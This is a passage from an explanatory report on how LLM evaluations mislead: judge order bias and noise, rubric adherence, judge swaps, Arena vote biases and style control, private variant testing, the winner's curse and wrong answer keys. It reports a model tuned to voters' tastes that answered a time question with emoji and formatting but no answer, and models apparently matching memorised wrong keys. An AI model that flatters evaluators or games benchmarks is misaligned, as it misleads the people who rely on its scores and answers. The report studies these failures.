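A model that should win 70% of the time would score 65% if answer order decided 24% of its pairs and 59% if order decided 53%, the lowest and highest rates in the table. As with other grading errors, the ranking stays the same if order decides the same share of every model's pairs, but it can change if the shares differ. For example, a model that should win 70% of the time would rank below one that should win 66% if order decided 40% of the first model's pairs and 10% of the second's.

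Letting the judge declare a tie increased disagreement between the two answer orders in six of the eight settings, because the judges often called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When Zarei and colleagues also made the judges analyse the summaries criterion by criterion before choosing, disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than in criterion-by-criterion judging with neither the tie option nor the prior analysis. With both changes, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the others were ties both times. Without human verdicts, nobody can tell how many of those ties were deserved.

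Grading one answer at a time avoids the effect of answer order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists its score options or criteria also affects the scores.

### Steady scores made of unsteady verdicts

Yorke's three identical runs differed by about a point overall, but between any two of them the outcome changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards the baseline. Yorke then changed the instructions and, in an earlier set of runs, the judge:

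| Change from the default judging setup | Change in score, in points | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | 21.2% |
| Accuracy as the main criterion | 0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | 4.1 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.2 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 4.0 | 35.0% |

Most of these changes do not reverse the winner. On an unchanged rerun, only 2.0% of prompts switched from one model to the other, and the other changed verdicts moved into or out of a tie. Yorke also chose two models with close scores, which makes unstable verdicts more common. Other judges are much steadier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that the share of comparisons on which repeated runs ever disagreed varied roughly 40-fold between judges.

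A judge swap that moves the score by 0.2 points hardly matters for ranking two models, but it matters a great deal to a developer who uses the individual verdicts, for example as training data or to find the prompts on which a new version got worse. The four-point shifts could change the ranking of models with close scores, but only if the shifts differ between models, and Yorke tested only one pair of models.

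### Do the verdicts follow the rubric?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) replaced Arena-Hard-Auto's loose criteria with a five-criterion rubric covering correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compared the two answers on each criterion, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and then gave an overall verdict.

Their first diagnostic, schematic adherence, measures how far the overall verdict follows from the five criterion scores. They fitted the equation

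overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

and a second version that added squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fitted better. If a judge always averaged its five scores, the equation would account for all the variation in its verdicts. This is the share it could not account for:

| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
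| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Unexplained variation is not necessarily error, because the instructions told the judge to weight the criteria differently for different tasks, and an equation with one set of weights can't capture that. A judge that put correctness first for a proof and style first for a poem would be following its instructions and would still leave some variation unexplained. But all the judges used the same rubric, so the instructions alone can't explain why DeepSeek-R1-32B left three times as much variation unexplained as GPT-4o-mini. When 90% of the variation in a judge's scores is unexplained, readers can learn very little from the rubric about what those scores measure. None of these is a leading judge today, and Feuer and colleagues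 did not test the benchmark's official judges.

The second diagnostic, psychometric validity, measures whether supposedly separate criteria pick up separate things. It is the average of three parts:

- Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a criterion's scores vary together across questions.
- A rescaled cross-loading ratio, which is high when a criterion tracks its own underlying factor more closely than any other.
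- One minus the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within a single one.

Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, so a judge's five scores carried little more information than one. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences between the models in that test, which ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A far better model will usually be more correct, more complete and better written. But completeness and conciseness often conflict, so a judge that told them apart should have produced a weaker correlation between those two.

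After the Bradley-Terry step, however, the same kind of equation explained 99.8% of the variation in the final rankings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the aggregation hides the uncertainty in the underlying verdicts. It has this effect for two reasons. First, averaging hundreds of verdicts removes most of the noise in them. Second, every model on Arena-Hard-Auto is compared only with the baseline, so a single strength score for each model can always reproduce its win rate exactly. The data contain no direct matches between the other models that could contradict the ranking.

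Averaging cancels random errors but not bias. For example, a judge might choose at random on 90% of prompts and pick the longer answer on the other 10%. A model that always writes more than the baseline would then win 55% of the time, and one that always writes less would win 45%. Over 500 prompts, the wordier model would rank higher in about 999 runs out of 1,000, even though quality affected none of the verdicts. A stable ranking is therefore evidence that the judge applies some standard consistently, but identifying that standard requires examining the verdicts.

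### Replies the program can't read

A judge sometimes leaves out the verdict label or writes it in the wrong format, so the program that reads the verdicts needs a fallback rule. Feuer and colleagues recorded no preference in such cases. Their program failed to read 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's in one setting. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it failed to read 33% of safety scores, 6% of style scores, and less than 0.5% of scores for each of the other three criteria.

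Counting unreadable verdicts as ties pulls scores towards 50%, and the formula is the same as for verdicts decided by answer order. If 40% of verdicts are unreadable, a model that should win 80% of the time would score 68%, and one that should win 30% would score 38%.

Other fallback rules can make accuracy appear to improve. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang and colleagues had two judges debate which answer was better for up to three rounds. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But an unreadable reply in the first round counted as a vote for answer A, and an unreadable reply in a later round left the previous verdict in place. If 30% of the first-round replies were unreadable, about half of those would be right by luck. If the judges later gave readable verdicts in those cases and 90% were right, accuracy would rise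 by 12 points even if the debate persuaded neither judge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from real persuasion because they did not store the raw replies.

Evaluators can easily detect the problem if they keep the judge's replies and count those without a readable verdict. In Yorke's main experiment, GPT-4.1 gave a readable verdict in all but four of 17,000 calls.

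### Replacing the judge

Judges need replacing when companies retire old models or release better ones. Yang and colleagues tested how upgrading a judge changes its agreement with human labels, using two families of models: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They used four datasets. LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample of Chatbot Arena votes contain pairs of answers, while the fourth, from *Judge's Verdict*, has single answers to technical questions.

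| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| *Judge's Verdict* | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Upgrading the judge from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B gave the only reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy on the paired datasets by more than 2.2 points. The stronger judges were less biased, but reversing the order of the answers still changed 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 32% of the smallest Qwen judge's, and some length bias remained. The best judge also depended on the dataset. Norman and colleagues found the same with 21 judges, among which Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench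 but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness.

A new judge can be about as accurate as the old one and still use the scoring scale differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores almost useless for telling proposals apart. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, and the defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the instructions restored part of the spread in scores.

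An evaluator can rescale old scores to correct a uniform shift, but not a change in ranking, because no rule based only on the old scores can separate two proposals that had the same old score but may get different new ones. In all three families, more than a third of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the new version, though rerunning the old version would also have changed some of them. Zhang and Yang suggest testing the new version with about 200 calls on examples of known quality before switching.

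The same difficulty appears when two teams run one benchmark with different judges. HealthBench, from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 medical conversations that a judge marks against a list of criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on open medical models, compares scores for gpt-oss-120b under three judges:

| Judge | Full benchmark | Hard subset | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
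| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma and Qwen graded the same set of answers. The GPT-4.1 scores come from OpenAI's run of the evaluated model at the same reasoning setting. Gemma's scores are higher than GPT-4.1's on the full benchmark but lower on the consensus subset, so adding a constant can't convert one judge's scores into the other's.

According to *JudgeArena* (2026), version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto has different prompts, new baselines and Gemini 2.5 as its official judge, so its scores no longer mean what they did. A score of 50% used to mean parity with a GPT-4 from 2023, and on the hard prompts it now means parity with o3-mini. To compare an old model with a new one, an evaluator has to score both on the same version of the benchmark, with the same judge and instructions.

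### Checking a rubric judge against experts

Many newer benchmarks give the judge a detailed rubric for each task and have it decide whether an answer meets each item. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, compares its judge, Qwen3.6-27B, with three legal experts who scored answers to 50 tasks using the same rubrics. On single items, the judge agreed with an expert 79.4% of the time on average, while chance alone would give about 50%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.589.

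Whether 79% is good depends on how often experts agree with each other. Over 4,052 rubric items for financial reports in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a judge and a financial analyst agreed 84.8% of the time on average, and two analysts agreed 81.1% of the time. The benchmark then keeps only the rubric items on which three judges all agree. That makes the marking more reliable, but it may also discard the items that most need expert judgment.

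The rubric affects how accurately judges grade. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a gain of about 27% in judges' accuracy when criteria written by experts replaced criteria written by models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clearer rubrics made judges more consistent with each other but did not bring their judgments closer to people's.

A judge can agree with experts and still give scores that are hard to compare with those from other judges. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B matched physicians' labels on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, slightly better than physicians matched one another. Yet when each graded gpt-oss-120b on the full benchmark, Gemma's score was almost seven points higher than GPT-4.1's. The difference came from the criteria written for individual conversations, which the physicians' labels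 did not cover.

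## Why human votes in model arenas can misrank models

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto rank models automatically, and both were tested by comparing their rankings with human votes on a single website, Arena. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its votes are better evidence of what visitors like than of which model is best. If the votes put models in the wrong order, an automatic judge can look accurate by making the same mistake.

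### From a vote to a score

The site picks the two anonymous models at random and reveals their names after the visitor chooses a reply or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking.

Arena discards some votes before it ranks models, but none of the filters described here checks whether the winning reply was correct. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter that thins out very common prompts, which removed around 10% of votes in July 2025. Another drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which were under 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded users whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal.

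A Bradley-Terry regression turns the remaining votes into one score per model. The regression gives more weight to rare kinds of battles because new models have had less time to collect votes. Arena acknowledges that this weighting widens the confidence intervals.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary single-model chats, a tenth of which it turns into battles between two random models. It found two new biases in these votes and added a term for each to the regression. Voters favoured the reply on the left, just as automatic judges can be swayed by the order of the answers. A model also had an advantage if it came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat.

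### How close the top models are

凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, gives these standings on the text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ±10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ±5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ±9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ±6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ±6 | 18,286 |
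| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ±4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ±9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ±3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ±5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ±4 | 64,074 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, leads Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh, by 24 points, so it should win about 53% of their battles. The models in seventh to tenth place are within two points of one another, and a two-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%.

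With gaps this small, a slight preference shared by the voters could change the order. Suppose some votes go to the friendlier reply regardless of content, and one model always writes the friendlier reply. If that model would otherwise be two points behind its rival, it would tie if voters decided about 0.6% of the battles between them on friendliness alone. Making up 24 points would take about 6.5%. A shared preference is a bias rather than noise, so the ± figures don't cover it and more votes wouldn't remove it.

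The standings also differ from other measures of the same models. Claude Fable 5.2 was tied for first on Epoch AI's benchmark index that month, but on the text leaderboard it has the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, which joined in February. On Arena's leaderboard for front-end web development, Fable 5.2 is first and Gemini 4 Carbon is fourth, 55 points behind. One plausible explanation is that both models in a typical chat battle answer the question well enough, so voters choose between them by style.

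### Style control

The site's operators recognised early that manner affects votes. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, published a ranking with "style control" on 28 August of that year. As Li and colleagues explain, it adds four features of the replies to the Bradley-Terry regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z values compare the two replies on length in tokens, number of headings, number of bold passages and number of lists. For length,

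z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The division expresses the difference in length relative to the total length of the two replies. A 20-token difference gives a z₁ of 0.02 between replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between replies of 40 and 20 tokens. Each γ measures how strongly its feature influences votes. The regression estimates the γ values together with the model strengths, but the style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths. AlpacaEval's correction fits a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas this regression uses the same four γ values for all models.

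If γ₁ were 0.3, for example, a model that always wrote twice as much as its opponents would have 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.1 added to the input of σ. It would then win 52.5% of its battles against equally good models, an advantage of about 17 points. In the November table, 17 points would raise the seventh model to the second model's score.

Li and colleagues found that length mattered most and that the three formatting features had much smaller effects. In their corrected 2024 ranking, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. These changes matched the experience of users who had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

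The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the correction removed the right amount. Like AlpacaEval's length control, the correction relies on observational data and can penalise a model whose longer replies are better. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that explains its steps on a reasoning question. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

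Using the same coefficients for every prompt is another simplification. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on its search leaderboard differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the standard Bradley-Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference.

That announcement would have been unnecessary if the ordinary ranking were already the default on every leaderboard. The FAQ also describes style control as part of Arena's current method, and LMArena has released the code for the style-controlled leaderboards. The default text ranking, including the November table, therefore almost certainly adjusts for length and formatting. Arena publishes data for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so anyone can see how much difference it makes.

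### Tone and emoji

A reply can be appealing in ways that the four features don't capture. In an April 2025 blog post, LMArena added the number of emoji and the tone of the reply to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive.

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose tone was more neutral, rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. On average, neutral replies lost to replies in every other tone except negative. Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

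A win rate of 64% corresponds to a gap of 100 points, about four times the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. Tone probably did not cause all of that gap. The cheerful models may also have been better, and Arena gives the same warning about unmeasured causes as it did for length. But if even a quarter of the gap came from tone, changing a model's tone could move its score by as much as the difference between first and tenth place.

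Arena said at the time that it would soon add sentiment control to every leaderboard category. Its FAQ mentions style control but not sentiment control, so the default scores may not adjust for a friendly tone.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick had already caused a controversy in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. A model listed as Maverick ranked near the top of the leaderboard, but it was not the model that people could download. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Arena's statement from that week. Arena said the entry, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for public review, said it would add the downloadable version to the site, and changed its policies.

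Surge AI, a company that sells human-made data and evaluations to AI developers, gives an example of the experimental version's replies. When asked what time it was, the model produced bold text, emoji and bulleted options but did not answer the question.

Voters did prefer these replies, so the score may have fairly measured how much they liked the experimental version. But it was a poor guide for someone deciding whether to use the downloadable model. The case also shows that a developer can tune a model to voters' tastes, and the later drop under sentiment control suggests that emoji and tone were part of the appeal.

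### When voters prefer a wrong answer

Surge also collected cases in which voters chose a false reply. In one, they preferred a reply stating that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan covers 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the winning reply misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz* that the losing reply had placed correctly.

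These examples show that such votes occur but not how common they are. Surge reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a result it reported under the heading "52% Wrong". The figure includes every kind of disagreement, even differences of taste, so it isn't a rate of factual errors. Some disagreement is also normal. Two human markers on MT-Bench disagreed 37% of the time when ties were counted.

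Surge has a commercial reason to criticise Arena, because it sells an alternative to volunteer votes. Surge also overlooks Arena's filters when it claims in its post that the site has no quality control. Arena has an interest in defending the votes too. LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding in May 2025 and, according to its FAQ, earns money by selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers.

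Careless fact-checking by voters can shrink a model's lead, as an invented example shows. Model A alone is right on 15% of prompts, model B alone is right on 5%, and on the other 80% the two replies are equally good, so each model wins half of those votes. If voters always chose the correct reply when only one was correct, A would win 15 + 40 = 55% of the battles, a lead of 35 Elo points. If they chose it only 60% of the time, A would win 9 + 2 + 40 = 51%, a lead of 7 Elo points. A low Youden's J in an automatic grader shrinks differences between models in the same way. A mild preference for B's manner could then put B ahead, even though it is less accurate.

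### Publishing the best of several variants

Votes can misrank models even if every voter is careful and impartial. LMArena's policy (2025) lets developers test unreleased models on the site under code names. Once a model has enough votes, the developer receives its rating privately, along with up to 20% of the votes, and the site removes the model. A developer can test several variants at once and release the one that scored highest.

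If the variants are equally good, the winner is the one with the luckiest votes. How much luck raises the winner's score depends on the standard error of a score and the number of variants. At 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 points, judging by the intervals in the November table.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points |
|---|---|---|
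| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 or 14 |

The best score among ten variants is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, which is enough to lift a model from tenth place to about fourth in the November table.

Variants usually also differ in how much voters like them, which raises the highest score further. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and the noise has one of 6. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10, and the best of ten exceeds the average by about 15 points, of which 10 are a real advantage with Arena's voters and 5 are luck. New votes will gradually remove the luck but not the real advantage. A rival that tests only one version cannot pick a better-liked one, so it may rank lower even if its models are just as good on average.

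### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how much developers used this opportunity. They combined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in the first three months of 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same three months. They identified another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for images. They found no private variants from academic labs.

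Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, and some had submitted models to it. The paper discloses this and says the study began because they suspected the site was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

#### How much selection adds

Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests several variants and keeps the best. In their summary, they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but in their main text they report about 50 points from 20 variants for the same simulation. These figures are hard to reconcile. By the rule in the table above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Both are far larger than the noise left after a few thousand votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from large real differences between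 the variants.

The Leaderboard Illusion describes a small experiment on the live Chatbot Arena site, in which the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, was submitted twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. With confidence intervals of about ±21 points, a 17-point gap could easily be chance, but a provider could have published only the higher score. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions.

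#### Training on arena data

Private testing also gives a developer more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

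To see what such data are worth, they trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of the training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto, with GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested it on MMLU:

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard-Auto | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
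| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but knowledge, as measured by MMLU, did not improve. The 500 test prompts came from Arena, so the training examples resembled them. The result shows that a developer can train a model to do better on Arena-style prompts when an LLM is the judge. It doesn't show how many points the same training would add to a score from human votes.

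#### Models that leave the site

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores of the models that remain, because the prompts change over time. For example, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

In a simulation with four models, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. Most early battles used the first task, and most later ones used the second. When D was retired after the first phase, B's early wins still counted, and B never faced D on the task where it would usually have lost. B and C finished higher than they did when all four models stayed, and A and D finished lower. The simulation used extreme win rates, so it shows that retirement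 can reorder models but not how often it has done so on the real site.

### Arena's reply

Arena welcomed some of the recommendations and disputed several claims. Its main argument about selection is that any advantage from luck in private testing soon shrinks towards zero, because the site keeps collecting votes after a model's release. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which is close to the 13 or 14 points that the simple rule gives for 50 equally good variants. Arena also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread behind the 100-point figure. This criticism is fair, because the figure depends heavily on that spread.

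Arena also argued that any substantial gain must come from a real improvement in the model, and that helping providers find their best model is good. This is true if votes are the measure of quality, but the variant that voters like best may be the one with the friendliest tone or the most attractive formatting, as the experimental Maverick suggests.

The other disputes were partly about definitions and presentation:

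- Arena gave the share of open models as 40.9% and accused the paper of reporting only 8.8%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.
- Arena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.
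- Arena noted that the two scores for the identical models had overlapping confidence intervals. This is true, but selection exploits exactly this kind of noise.
- Arena pointed out that the training experiment used an LLM judge and no human votes.

Arena's May 2025 policy also promised to label a score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if the site had tested more than ten models in parallel before release. A provider with exactly ten variants would have avoided the label, although ten are enough to add about 1.5 standard errors to the score. In September 2025, Arena introduced a broader "preliminary" tag for any model that it had tested anonymously before release, which stays until the model has enough fresh votes. If the old votes remain in the calculation, the fresh ones reduce the lucky excess in the score but don't remove it. A model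 with 3,000 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones would keep 60% of that excess.

In its first short replies to criticism on Twitter, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this did not address the problem, because a company can still test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. He wanted the leaderboard to state how many variants a company had tested and the score of each.

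Arena's longer reply addressed selection but did not give the number of variants tested privately. According to the current FAQ, a code-named model enters the public ranking only if its developer releases it. Readers can see from the preliminary tag that private testing took place, but they can't work out how much it might have raised the model's score without knowing how many variants were tested.

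### How often the top model is really the best

A leaderboard tends to overstate its winner even if no developer tests anything privately. When many models are similar in quality, the one in first place has probably had some luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* using the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks, ranked the 173 models on it and recorded how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled down the average excess to match the lower noise of the full test.

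Two models tied for first place at 79.2%, a score inflated by an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. In the resampled rankings, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time and the third model 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues placed 13 models in a leading group that the test could not separate. Across 14 benchmarks, the inflation of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

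*The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task, on data modelled on version 2 of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. A method that lists every plausible winner, and includes the true one at least 95% of the time, produced lists of 8 to 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed similar instability.

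A narrow lead is even harder to trust when the developer may have privately tested several variants and published only the best. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 cases on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard in which one provider's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the difference was not statistically significant even before accounting for selection. The leaderboard's top model did have a significant lead. Under moderate assumptions, that lead would have remained significant if its developer had chosen from a dozen variants, but not from 27.

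The calculation depends on how similar the variants are. Sibling models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so testing another sibling on the same questions adds less chance of a lucky high score than testing an unrelated model would. Yang and Chen estimate that 27 related variants require the same statistical adjustment as 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity probably reduces the effect of luck less on Arena, where different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so even identical models can score quite differently by chance.

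Arena shows the uncertainty as a range of ranks. It defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of other models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. On the rounded November figures, Gemini 4 Carbon could rank anywhere from first to third. Claude Fable 5.2, in seventh place, could rank as high as third.

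First place on that table is less likely to be due to noise than the ICML result might suggest. If the ± figures are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, Carbon has about an 87% chance of having the highest true score, without adjusting for the winner's curse. That chance would be lower if Google had picked Carbon from several privately tested variants based on their votes. The score also measures only what Arena's voters prefer after the correction for length and formatting, so 87% is not the probability that Carbon gives the most accurate answers.

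## Wrong answer keys and faulty automatic checkers

Answer keys and test programs are free of judges' and voters' biases towards long, friendly or familiar answers, but the people who write the keys and tests make mistakes. A key can be wrong or ambiguous. A program can mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote it in an unexpected form, and a set of tests can reject working code or accept code that doesn't do the job.

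### A few wrong keys in a near-perfect score

Suppose the answer key for a 1,000-question short-answer test contains 30 wrong answers. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97%. A model that has memorised the key scores 100%, although 30 of its answers are wrong. Their true scores are 100% and 97%, so the test ranks the two models in the wrong order.

A model can outscore the perfect model without memorising the whole key. It might get 965 of the 970 correctly keyed questions right, repeat the wrong key on 10 of the other 30 and answer the remaining 20 correctly. Its true score is 98.5%, but it earns 975 marks, or 97.5%, which is half a percentage point more than the perfect model gets.

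For a model that has never seen the key, the damage is at most three points (in terms of the earlier error formula, sensitivity is 97% and specificity is close to 100%). But as the model improves, correct answers make up a growing share of its apparent mistakes:

| True score | Judged score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 3% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 22.4% | 11% |
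| 90% | 87.3% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 100% |

These figures assume that the wrong keys are spread evenly across the questions and that a wrong answer never matches a wrong key. A developer who studied the 50% model's failures would hardly notice the faulty keys, but three out of four of the 99% model's failures would be correct answers marked wrong. Leading models often score within a point or two of each other, so even a 3% fault rate can determine their ranking.

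### Audits of answer keys

The best-known early audit is of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge whose questions students gathered from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 of the questions, 100 from each of 57 subjects, and trace them to their original source where possible. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample and, after adjusting for the subjects' different sizes, estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. In one logic question, the key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two are equivalent.

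Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of 100 questions. About a third of the questions had the wrong answer key, and most of the other faults were unclear wording. Ten leading models of the time scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without faults.

The changes in rank are less impressive than they look. Gema and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology, but 16th is its rank among all the models on a large leaderboard, and first is its rank among only ten. Within those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 sound questions were left, so one question separates a score of 93% from one of 91%.

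In law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the answer key, since ability alone should not lead them to a wrong answer. That is plausible for logic, but many law questions fail to state that they assume US law, and a model that makes the same assumption can match the key without having seen it.

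#### Humanity's Last Exam

Writing harder questions made the problem worse. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, first put every proposed question to several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions had passed this test and went on to human reviewers.

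This filter removes easy questions but lets through questions with wrong keys, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong and the question looks hard. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 80% of the others. The filter leaves 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees the questions.

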